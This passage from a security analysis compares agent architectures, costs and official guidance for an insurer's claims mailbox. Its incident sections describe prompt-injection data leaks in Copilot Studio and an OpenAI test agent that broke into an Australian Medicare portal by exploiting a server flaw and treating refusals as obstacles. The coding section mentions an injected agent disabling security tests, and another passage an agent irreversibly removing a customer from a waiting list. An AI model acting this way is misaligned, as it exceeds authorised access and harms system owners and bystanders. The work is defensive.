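The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-21520. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 and lists it as not exploited, although an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by an employee. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies it as command injection. But David C doubts that the usual fix for command injection can work on a language model.

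The history of the patch partly supports him. Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January, but Claw Times, a small news site, reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. Capsule had found a similar flaw in Agentforce, the agent product of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce fixed that scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' e-mail actions. Confirmation can stop an attack that the model doesn't recognise, but only if the person confirming is paying attention.

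The proxy design could have blocked this leak, because the data left through a tool call with a recipient and a gateway could have refused any address that wasn't on the customer's file. As with the windscreen e-mail, that rule alone would not stop an attacker who was also a customer. A fixed workflow for processing forms would have had no step for looking up other customers.

### An agent that exceeded its task

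In June 2026, an agent entered an Australian government health portal without any outsider tricking it. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes an internal OpenAI test in which the agent was looking for public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The government has a website for such figures called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, named after the country's public health insurance scheme.

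Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

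In its first notification, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or credentials. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the portal doesn't hold individual records. But the Ukrainian news site 24tv, reporting second-hand on a later OpenAI statement, writes that the agent did read some credentials.

The test file also caused some early confusion. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, he said the agent had written files to the server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had described the file two weeks earlier, in its e-mail to the agency that runs the portal.

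The government's systems failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The team e-mailed the agency on 10 September through an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

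The portal had a conventional security flaw that a human intruder could also have used. But OpenAI had also given an agent without the usual safeguards a way to send requests to live websites, and the agent treated a refusal as something to get around. OpenAI's invoice agent, which tried to renew a subscription nobody had authorised, had the same fault on a much smaller scale.

CaMeL's protection against prompt injection would not have been enough, because the planner itself could have written the harmful step. A list of approved websites might also have failed, because a public statistics portal could reasonably have been on it. A gateway would have needed a stricter rule, such as letting the agent choose among the portal's published reports but not write its own requests to the server.

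According to 24tv, OpenAI paused tool-using training for its most capable models and replaced their direct web access with cached pages. An agent that reads cached pages can't send anything to the original site, but it also can't run a new search there. A company could get a similar result from an orchestrated design in which ordinary code downloads reports and the model only reads them.

The insurer's agent has only three narrow tools, so it has few ways to get around a refusal. But the insurer should also expect other people's agents to visit its public website, which the architecture it chose for the claims mailbox does not protect.

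### The internal AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, as Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports. North Korea denies it.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's initial report. In June an engineer on the wallet team installed a tampered software package. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

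On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of the devices had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on the company's servers. Nine days later the attackers deployed their own container and ran the script that emptied the wallets. Binance and its partners later froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

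The press accounts of the report do not explain what the tool could read or how it helped the attackers reach the two devices. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling". That phrase could describe prompt injection, a software bug, or a tool that worked as intended and carried out requests from someone using an employee's computer.

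The answer determines whether a different architecture would have helped. If the tool could control colleagues' devices when the employee could not, it was a confused deputy, and limiting it to the employee's own permissions would have blocked this step. If the employee already had that access, the attackers could have done the same thing without the tool. In either case, a gateway would have identified the attackers as the employee. Its log might still have shown one engineer's account using the tool on two colleagues' machines, which would have given staff nine days to notice.

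dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* points out that Binance does not conclude that AI carried out the transfers, and that the findings are preliminary. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, regards the use of the AI tool as the new part of the attack. But UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports his view that the other steps needed no language model. He includes the overly broad deployment permissions among them. Without that permission, the stolen devices would have been much less useful to the thieves, whatever the AI tool could do.

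Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and its access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). Rebuilding both would make sense under any of the explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over another.

### A poisoned gateway

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that follows the proxy design, on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* gives the takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account as the suspected cause.

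The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their release process. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* explains that this gave the group the maintainer's credentials.

Once installed, the package collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for model providers, and sent them to the attackers. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a company that inspected only that code would have found nothing wrong.

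The malware was discovered by luck when a bug in it crashed a machine at the research company FutureSearch, which then investigated. Integrity360, a security company, puts the first malicious release at 10:39 UTC and the discovery 69 minutes later, at 11:48. LiteLLM had around 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 160,000 in an average 69 minutes. Many downloads are automatic or fetch older versions, so far fewer companies may have installed the malicious code. Trend Micro nevertheless advised anyone who had updated since 24 March to assume that their keys were stolen.

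This was a conventional attack on a software supplier and did not depend on a model misreading anything. It could also affect a direct agent or a fixed workflow that used LiteLLM to call its models. But a gateway holds more keys than most packages, and if LiteLLM also handles the insurer's MCP traffic, these could include the key to the claims database.

The insurer can reduce the risk by installing only releases it has tested and by waiting a few days before adopting a new one. It can also allow the gateway to connect only to the model providers and tools it needs. An exact list of allowed destinations would have excluded the address the attackers registered, which resembled LiteLLM's own and which a person skimming a log might have accepted.

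### Where a different design would have helped

The table assumes that the organisation had written suitable rules or a suitable program before the incident.

| Case | Type of event | Would a proxy have stopped it? | Would a fixed workflow have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | Probably not, because the data left in an answer | Yes, if it displayed answers as plain text |
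| SearchLeak | Demonstration | Unclear, because the attack also used web flaws | Possibly, if it blocked the route through Bing |
| Copilot Studio | Demonstration | Yes, with a rule about recipients | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Agent exceeded its task | Only with a rule about the form of each request | Yes, if code fetched the reports |
| Binance | Theft | Unknown | Unknown |
| LiteLLM | Theft of credentials | No, because the gateway was the target | No, if it used LiteLLM |

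The three demonstrations used prompt injection, and none has a confirmed victim. In the two criminal attacks, the thieves got in with malware and stolen credentials. An insurer with a limited budget should therefore narrow broad permissions and protect its keys at least as urgently as it buys a defence against injection.

Injection may cause real losses that go undetected. When the windscreen attack succeeds, the log contains an ordinary database search and an ordinary reply, and the twenty customers affected never saw the e-mail. Malware that crashes a computer or a theft that empties a wallet is much easier to discover. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is reliable only if Microsoft could have detected such an attack.

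None of the six incidents clearly involved a fixed workflow or a system like CaMeL, so the entries in the fixed-workflow column come from reasoning about the design rather than from a system that withstood an attack. The absence of such cases could mean that these systems are safer, but it could equally mean that few companies use them or that no outsider has tried to break them.

### Incidents that never become public

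Three of the six cases concern Microsoft, but that doesn't show its agents are less safe than those of a company that publishes nothing. Security researchers have good reason to study popular products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, because a flaw there affects many companies and brings its discoverer attention. An insurer that finds a flaw in its own homemade agent may never disclose it.

The vulnerability catalogue is uneven even for major products. Capsule found two flaws that worked in much the same way, but CSO reports that only the one in Microsoft's product had received a catalogue number. A count of numbered vulnerabilities would omit the other.

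Companies also rarely publish the attacks they stop. Binance reported blocking 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, but the total alone doesn't show which control worked or whether any of the attacks involved an AI tool. A design that stopped 999 attacks and missed one would appear in the public record only for the miss, so nobody can calculate how often a gateway or a workflow fails without details of the attacks it blocked.

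When an agent exceeds its task, the company running it may be the only one able to discover what happened. After Reuters reported on another episode, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A useful standard would require companies to report the agent's permissions, what started the incident, the route the data took and the control that stopped it. If companies also reported blocked attempts, other organisations could compare the designs' successes as well as their failures.

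## What each design costs to build and run

Building and running an agent takes model usage, engineering, upkeep of its rules, and people's time to approve its actions. It also involves delays and tasks the agent fails to finish. The proportions differ among the three designs.

| Cost | Direct | Proxy | Orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | The whole context at every step | The same, or much more if a model writes the rules | Low in a fixed workflow, high if a model writes and repairs a program |
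| Delay | The model's own response time | A few milliseconds more per call, if ordinary code does the checking | Less if code replaces model calls |
| Engineering | Little at first | A gateway, logins and keys | Code and tests for every kind of request |
| Upkeep | Prompts and account permissions | Rules for every tool | A new branch for every new kind of request |
| Human approvals | Every risky action | Calls that the rules refer to a person | Exceptions |
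| Lost tasks | Fewest | Those that need a wrongly refused call | Those that nobody planned for |

### A hundred thousand tasks a month

In the CapLite study by Xu and colleagues, the undefended agent used 28.0k tokens per task, Progent used 63.4k, CaMeL used 93.7k and CapLite used 17.1k.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same rates for GPT-6.2 Sol. The study counts input and output tokens together. If nine in ten are input, a million tokens cost 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $10 = $2.80.

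The last column of the table assumes that a clerk finishes each task the agent could not, taking five minutes at $24 an hour, or $2 per task.

| System | Tokens a month | Model bill | Tasks finished | Model cost per finished task | Clerks' time for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (direct) | 2.80 billion | $7,840 | 59,400 | $0.13 | $81,200 |
| Progent (proxy) | 6.34 billion | $17,750 | 43,800 | $0.41 | $112,400 |
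| CaMeL (orchestrated) | 9.37 billion | $26,240 | 24,900 | $1.05 | $150,200 |
| CapLite (orchestrated) | 1.71 billion | $4,790 | 28,100 | $0.17 | $143,800 |

CapLite has the smallest model bill, but the undefended agent is slightly cheaper per finished task because it finishes twice as many. Clerks' time costs far more than tokens in every row. Compared with the undefended agent, CapLite saves about $3,050 a month on tokens but adds $62,600 in clerks' wages. An insurer comparing designs should therefore measure completion rates on its own mail before comparing token counts.

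The completion rates come from runs without attacks because most e-mails are harmless, but the token counts are averages over mostly attacked runs. The order is the same if we use the completion rates under attack.

A proxy doesn't have to cost as much as Progent. Narisetty and colleagues found that having a model write and update Progent's policies took about 15 times as many model calls per task. A gateway that enforces the insurer's own four rules makes none of those extra calls, so its model costs should be close to the undefended agent's.

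### What stronger models and caching change

Most of the models in the study were small, and small models waste tokens on failed attempts. With CaMeL, Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls on one task without ever running a tool, while CapLite finished the same task with four. CaMeL does better with stronger models. In the earlier test with OpenAI's o3, it completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues. A finished task therefore costs about three times as much with CaMeL as without it, compared with eight times in the table.

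The choice of model affects the cost more than the choice of design. At Claude Haiku 5.5's rates, the undefended agent's 2.80 billion tokens cost $392. At Claude Fable 5.2's rates they cost $31,360, which is 80 times as much. By comparison, the most expensive design in the table uses only about five and a half times as many tokens as the cheapest. A cheaper model may also finish fewer tasks, which would show in the clerks' column. These prices change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price one-fifth below that of Fable 5.1, and recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

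Caching helps the direct design in particular, because the agent resends its context at every step and the provider can reuse its earlier processing of it. On Sonnet 5.5, this reused input costs $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate. If 80% of the undefended agent's input came from the cache and the insurer paid the higher rate for storing the rest, its bill would fall from $7,840 to about $4,260. The 80% assumption may be low for long sessions. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's best coding workloads reached 96%.

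A fixed workflow can use a different discount, Anthropic's half price for batches of requests that can wait. An insurer could use it to sort mail overnight. Anthropic offers no batch mode for its hosted agents. Running the loop on its platform adds $0.08 per hour of active session, or only $67 a month if each of the 100,000 tasks takes 30 seconds.

Having to keep data in one place can also raise the price. OpenAI, for example, charges 10% more to run its recent models in a chosen region.

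### Is orchestration always more expensive?

CapLite's token count already shows that it isn't, at least before counting lost tasks. A fixed workflow can save much more. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a platform that starts with an agent and turns recurring tasks into ordinary programs once they have run cleanly often enough. When a program fails or the task changes, the platform returns the work to a more flexible design. The paper puts an agent-led run at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a mixed run at 1,000 to 5,000, and a run with no model at zero. If the insurer's workflow used 3,000 tokens per e-mail to classify it and draft a reply, 100,000 e-mails would cost about $840 at the same rates.

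*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. Models translated programs from COBOL, an old business language, with either ordinary code or the model controlling the steps. In the category with the largest gap, each successful translation cost about $40 when code was in control and more than $140 when the model was. The model's extra planning did not improve correctness proportionally.

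*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports the opposite result for another programming project. A simple agent loop produced the same deliverable as a multi-agent workflow for about 40% of the cost. The agent searched for the lines it needed and wrote small scripts to handle them. A second loop received similar guidance, but its software did not enforce the rules, and it remained expensive.

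These results are consistent if cost depends on whether the program removes or adds model calls. Code that chooses the next translation step replaces a call to the model, while a team of agents needs extra calls to pass work between them. *The Harness Effect* (2026) also suggests that the surrounding software itself affects cost. The AI company Writer kept six models and 22 business tasks the same, replaced a conventional agent loop with its own product, and cut the average cost per task from $0.21 to $0.12. Writer sells the product, so this is weaker evidence than the translation project.

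### Delay and approvals

A rule check in ordinary code adds almost no delay. *aiAuthZ* (2026) measured 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds for a local policy decision. A whole gateway takes longer because it also identifies the caller and fetches credentials. PayPal's gateway to its models added 4 milliseconds at the median and 11 at the 99th percentile, but the test used a simulated model and excluded response processing, so some production requests will take longer. The permission filter in Arceo and Narsing's study added 19 milliseconds, about 14 of which were spent contacting the login server. All of these delays are small compared with a hosted model's response time of three to seven seconds.

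Checking with a model is slower. In *Governed MCP* (2026), each check by a small model took about 358 milliseconds, which limits one checker to 2.8 tool calls a second. The insurer's 100,000 tasks would average well below that rate. PayPal's busiest workload reaches 1,000 requests a second and would need hundreds of these checkers.

Extra model calls cause most of the avoidable delay. If the burst-pipe e-mail takes four calls at three to seven seconds each, the customer waits 12 to 28 seconds. Fifteen times as many calls would take three to seven minutes, unless the policy calls are shorter. That delay hardly matters for e-mail, but it would make a telephone agent unusable.

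Replacing model calls with code shortens running time. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) ran a 67-step workflow as a program in under 45 seconds. It estimated, by calculation rather than measurement, that an agent choosing each step would need 30 to 60 minutes.

A gateway can also save time when an agent has thousands of tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that offering the model only the 15 most relevant tools at Alibaba Cloud cut the average time to select one from 56 seconds to 6.

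Human approval is much slower and more expensive than any of these checks. Spending 30 seconds approving each of 100,000 replies a month takes 833 hours of clerks' time, which costs $20,000 at the same wage, more than twice the direct agent's model bill.

Stricter software can reduce the number of questions people have to answer. In Xu and colleagues' runs without attacks, CapLite stopped to ask for confirmation in 123 of 1,455 tasks. At that rate, the insurer's staff would spend 70 hours a month answering about 8,500 questions. Xu and colleagues counted every such task as a failure because nobody was there to answer, so some of CapLite's recorded failures were tasks waiting for approval.

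### Building the system and maintaining the rules

A direct agent can be working within hours. PayPal's gateway and its supporting services contain about 52,000 lines of code, plus 35,000 lines of tests for part of that code. Sasidharan and colleagues don't report the build time or team size, and neither do the other studies, so nobody can yet compare the three designs on staffing.

PayPal spreads that work over more than 12,000 developers and roughly 200 billion tokens a day. At $2.80 per million, those tokens would cost about $17 million a month, so even a large engineering team would be a small part of the total. For the insurer, one full-time engineer at an assumed $15,000 a month would cost almost twice as much as the direct agent's tokens, so an insurer with one mailbox should buy a gateway or put the checks in its three tools. PayPal first tried an existing product, whose basic routing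 worked but which lacked features PayPal needed, such as support for live voice calls and budgets for each part of the organisation.

The orchestrated design relies on exchanges between the program's components. In the investment system that Yu and colleagues built, each of the seven test questions took between five and 41 exchanges, but answers still arrived in under a minute. The larger burden falls on engineers, who have to test and monitor each connection and update the separate containers that the components run in.

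Rules need maintenance too, because whenever the insurer adds a product or a tool, somebody has to decide what the agent may do with it. A mistake can block legitimate work for every customer. PayPal first runs new spending rules in "shadow mode", in which the gateway records the requests a rule would have blocked but lets them through. Spending limits set by individual business units need a second person's approval unless the platform's administrators have waived it. Rules also refer to department leaders instead of listing teams, so when a team moves to another department, the right rules apply without anyone editing them.

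The insurer could run its rule about reply addresses in shadow mode for a week to count the tasks that would have failed because the customer wrote from an address that isn't on their file.

### Running a model in-house

Xu and colleagues' experiments took about 150 hours on Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics cards. The main comparison alone used about 4.6 billion tokens, so each card processed at least 30 million tokens an hour. At that speed, a single card could process the direct agent's 2.80 billion tokens, a month's work, in about 92 hours.

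The reason to run a small model in-house is to keep the data there, since it is still no cheaper than a small hosted one. At Haiku 5.5's rates, the hosted bill is $392 a month, which pays for about four hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Even if the card were free, the insurer would lose money in any month when the model needed a day's maintenance.

A large open-weight model needs far more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 GB of memory and so needs eight of Nvidia's 141 GB H200 cards. Running them all month takes 5,840 card-hours. Self-hosting would match the $7,840 bill at Sonnet 5.5's rates only if each card cost no more than $1.34 an hour, including power and staff. At Fable 5.2's rates, the limit is $5.37. Caching lowers the hosted bill and therefore both limits. Self-hosting becomes more attractive if other work keeps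 the cards busy, because the insurer pays for them whether or not any mail arrives.

### Is the direct design cheapest?

Sasidharan and colleagues accept that connecting each application directly to a model provider works for one team and one model. But at PayPal's size, it left provider keys in many applications, with no central place to revoke them and no reliable way to trace a call to the person who authorised it.

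Those problems become expensive after an incident, when investigators have to find every key the agent could use, replace it, and work out which records left the company. A central log makes this quicker, but it also takes engineering work. PayPal's first usage log silently lost records when its queue was full or a client disconnected, so the team moved logging into the proxy, which writes an entry even when a request fails.

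The insurer can estimate when a gateway would pay for itself. Suppose a leak of the claims database costs $250,000 in investigation, customer notices and compensation, and a purchased gateway takes a third of an engineer's time, or $5,000 a month. Ignoring the licence fee, the gateway pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a leak by two percentage points a month, or prevents about one leak every four years. If ten similar agents share the gateway at the same total cost, the reduction needed for each falls to 0.2 points. Limiting the agent's database account to one claim might reduce the risk nearly as much for less money, so the insurer should do that first and count only the remaining risk when deciding whether to buy a gateway.

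An organisation can start with a direct agent and add a gateway later. PayPal put its new proxy in front of the existing service and moved functions to it one at a time, without asking any team to change its application.

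## Which organisations and tasks each design suits

A fixed workflow suits the common requests in the claims mailbox, with a credential that opens one claim and a clerk to handle all other requests. This design fits because strangers write to the mailbox, its records are private, and most of its e-mails resemble one another. An organisation whose work differs on any of these points may need a different design.

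### The conditions that decide

| Condition | Question to ask | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data | Would disclosing a single record hurt somebody? | How narrow the agent's access must be |
| Outsiders' content | Can a stranger write anything the model reads? | Which actions the model may choose |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the agent's worst action? | Where to put fixed limits and approvals |
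| Predictability | Could a programmer list the steps in advance? | Whether a program can run the task |
| Number of agents | How many agents use the same systems? | Whether to put the rules in one gateway |
| Capacity | Who will maintain the rules and revoke old access? | Which tasks to attempt at all |

The predictability of the work is a good first criterion because it can rule out a design. If a programmer can list the steps for most of the work, a program should usually control them, since that leaves an attacker fewer choices to influence. If each step depends on the result of the last, as in debugging, a fixed program can't handle the work, and the organisation has to choose between a direct agent and a proxy.

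Where to limit an agent depends on whether its effects can be reversed. OpenAI recommends working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before something independent of it has to make a decision. An agent that can only read data can still do lasting harm if it discloses that data, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

Agents also take irreversible actions when nobody is attacking them. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it.

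As that case shows, an agent can do harm by misjudging its task, even without an attacker. This casts doubt on a shortcut that Clinton offers. He asks four questions about each proposed agent: what untrusted content it reads, what actions it can take and under whose identity, how large its blast radius is, and how well the company can observe it. If the agent reads nothing that an attacker could have written, he puts the agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly, but the other three questions still need answers.

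Every design is limited by the organisation's capacity to maintain it. A rule about confidential data works only if somebody has classified the data, and a gateway can identify callers only if the company keeps an accurate list of its staff and agents. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that organisations are deploying agents while still trying to get these basics right for human users. An organisation in that position should choose an easier task for its agent, because rules that nobody maintains soon stop matching the work.

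### What the official and commercial guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand give the most cautious advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive work, they suggest first considering alternatives to agents, including dropping a process that has little value.

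A sensible reading of the agencies' restriction to low-risk tasks is that organisations should begin with such tasks and be able to justify each step beyond them. Taken literally, the restriction would rule out the claims mailbox and most uses of agents in a hospital or a bank. But the agencies also describe controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval and credentials issued at the moment of use, which a company using agents only for low-risk tasks would hardly need. The short notice from CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies among the six, omits the restriction and warns against broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data.

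Private-sector guidance is more permissive. OpenAI and Clinton assume that companies will give agents sensitive work, and they explain how to limit the consequences. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announces a longer guide based on "zero trust", the principle of verifying every request and assuming an intruder is already inside. It sorts controls into three tiers by an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk.

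According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), the lowest of the guide's three tiers of controls is enough on its own only for small teams. Most organisations should aim for the middle tier, and the highest is for regulated industries and others for whom a breach would be severe. Even the lowest tier requires short-lived tokens, and permanent API keys count as a gap to close. The middle tier adds a separate sandbox for each agent and records that nobody can alter. Anthropic calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. "Advanced" can therefore mean the middle or the highest tier, and a buyer whose supplier promises it should ask for a list of the controls included.

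According to Help Net Security, the SANS Institute and AWS warn companies in their guidance not to rely on the model for security. They recommend keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them and sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is.

NIST, the US standards agency, has concentrated on identity. In *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against shared passwords, permanent keys, agents that run under an employee's own account and heavy reliance on human approval. NIST published ten principles in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published its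 detailed practice guide.

Another October document, from NIST and two security agencies, covers incidents in which an agent departs from its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that it doesn't count prompt injection as such a departure. The insurer's windscreen attack would therefore fall outside the definition. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that these limits leave ordinary companies with little help.

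These publishers all want limits that hold when the model is wrong, access that is narrow and expires soon, and a person's approval for the most consequential actions. Much of this describes a proxy design, and the six agencies recommend a central policy check on each request. They give the orchestrated design less attention, though they advise developers to define explicit control flows that bound an agent's planning. The agencies, OpenAI and NIST offer expert judgement rather than tests that compare architectures, so their emphasis on policy checks is weak evidence against a fixed workflow.

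Several of the publishers also have products to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents, AWS sells a policy gateway, and Pomerium sells access-control software. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* dismisses Anthropic's guide as a commercial because the guide names no authors or sources. Security agencies have the opposite incentive, since they share the blame for a breach and gain nothing when an agent speeds up a company's work. A control that both groups recommend deserves some weight for that reason, but a company should discount both groups' advice a little when deciding whether to adopt an agent at all.

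### Legal duties that affect the design

Data protection law doesn't prescribe an architecture, but some designs make compliance much easier.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a contract with any firm that processes personal data on its behalf. That firm must act only on documented instructions, protect the data, get authorisation before passing it to subcontractors, and delete or return it when the work ends. This applies to a model provider and to an outside company that runs a tool server and handles customers' data for the insurer. A direct agent with ten outside connectors could need ten such contracts.

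The GDPR also requires data minimisation: personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. By default, companies must limit how much data they process, how long they keep it and who can access it. The UK's version of the law keeps these duties. An insurer would struggle to justify giving an agent access to 200,000 claims to answer one e-mail, but it could easily defend a program that sorts the e-mail without sending the claim to the model.

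In the US, the health-privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with a supplier before the supplier handles patient information for the hospital. This applies even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. Hospitals must also use and disclose only the minimum information necessary, with some exceptions, such as disclosures to another provider for treatment. Their systems must record activity involving electronic health information.

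Financial firms need records that show who authorised a transaction. Fisher and Galluzzo single out finance and health as sectors that need non-repudiation, meaning that whoever authorised an action can't credibly deny it later. A shared account for agents makes non-repudiation very difficult. US securities brokers must keep business communications for at least three years, which would include an agent's messages to clients. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers.

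Record-keeping can conflict with data minimisation. A broker has to keep its own copy of a message to a client even if its model provider stores nothing. But it doesn't have to keep every page the model read before writing the message, so it can still follow OpenAI's advice to minimise logs. A gateway or a program makes this easier because ordinary code can control what is logged.

### A 30-person firm with one assistant

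An architects' practice wants to use a provider's assistant to search its shared drive, summarise contracts and draft e-mails. Nobody can list in advance the questions staff will ask, so a fixed workflow won't work. The practice also has no security engineer to maintain a gateway. A direct agent that the provider runs is therefore the reasonable choice, as long as the practice limits it to reading and drafting.

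The firm should first correct the sharing settings on its folders. The assistant can find anything its user may open, and somebody probably shared a payroll spreadsheet with the whole office years ago. Nobody noticed because it was buried several folders deep, but a question about salaries could now bring it up at once. Correcting the settings would take an afternoon and protect the firm better than most security products. The firm should also deny the assistant access to payroll and personnel files, in line with the agencies' advice on sensitive tasks.

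Not all internal documents are trustworthy, since the drive holds job applications, suppliers' brochures and clients' attachments. Clinton recommends that an assistant that handles e-mail and reads web results only create drafts by default. The firm should follow this advice and remove the tools for sending and deleting. It should also turn off web access while the assistant reads internal files, if the product allows this, because EchoLeak showed that data can escape without a send tool.

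Claude Cowork can stream a record of every tool call to a customer's monitoring system, but a firm this size probably has no such system and nobody to watch it. The single switch that disables all connectors, including those in active sessions, is more useful here, and at least two people should know where to find it. Clinton acknowledged in July that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not include Cowork's activity. A law firm that must keep records of this activity would need to save the stream or choose another product.

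The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that compliance costs burden smaller firms more. By using a provider's platform, the practice shares the cost of security work with the provider's other customers. But it has to trust settings it can't inspect, which is another reason to keep its most sensitive files out of the system.

### A software company with coding agents

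Coding is unpredictable work, so the agent should choose its own steps. Code changes are also easy to undo until they reach production, so a company can give the agent a lot of freedom before that point and very little after it.

Anthropic does this itself. Clinton reports that by July, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review. The agent runs on temporary virtual machines, separate from the company's production keys, and a person reviews each change before it is merged. A company that copies this arrangement also gets better records. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that when an agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account, nobody can reliably tell later whether the developer or the agent took a particular action.

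AWS divides the controls for coding agents into those that influence what the agent writes and those that check what reaches production. The checks matter more against an attack because they work regardless of what the agent has read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that, while fixing a bug in a private repository, reads hidden instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes before they reach customers, though the agent's work may be wasted.

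This works only if the agent can't change the checks. One of the attacks in INFUSE turned off error checking in a build script, a small edit that a reviewer could easily miss. The company should require a second person to approve changes to build scripts, security tests and the list of outside packages. Reviewers can't study every line when an agent writes half the code, so they should concentrate on these files.

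The result combines two designs. The model directs the work inside the temporary machine, while an ordinary program outside it runs the tests, collects the approvals and releases the software. That program checks the agent's code as it would any other input. The company needs to keep customers' data off the temporary machine, for instance by testing with invented records. It doesn't need a policy engine to check each shell command, and Nguyen and colleagues found no clear benefit from simplified versions of one.

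### A hospital answering patients' messages

A fixed workflow suits a US hospital that uses an LLM to handle patients' messages about appointments, prescriptions, bills and symptoms. Many of these messages are routine. Anyone with a patient account can send text to the model, the records are among the most sensitive kinds of data, and a mistake could injure somebody.

The hospital's program identifies the patient from the login, and a model sorts the message into one of a few categories. For a question about an appointment, the program fetches that patient's bookings and fills in a template. For a billing question, the model drafts a reply from that patient's account, and a clerk sends it. Clinical questions go to a nurse. The program never loads another patient's record, so instructions hidden in text cannot expose anyone else's data.

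I worry more about sorting errors than attackers here. If the model files "tightness in my chest since Tuesday" under appointments, the patient may get a polite note about next month's booking. Ordinary code should therefore search every message for warning signs and send any match to a nurse, whatever category the model chose. This code can raise a message's urgency but never lower it. Staff should also review a daily sample of the messages the program answered alone, because no list of warning signs is complete.

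Booking needs the same care, as the waiting-list incident shows. An agent with general access to the calendar might make room for one patient by cancelling another's appointment. This can't happen if the program's only booking step is to take a free slot.

The hospital needs a business associate agreement with the model's provider and should check that the chosen model's retention terms are compatible with it. The six agencies would presumably call this a sensitive task and advise against using an agent for it. But they define agents as systems that make decisions and take actions towards a goal, and a program that uses a model to sort messages and word replies does little of either. The hospital can use such a program to save staff some typing while still following the intent of the agencies' advice.

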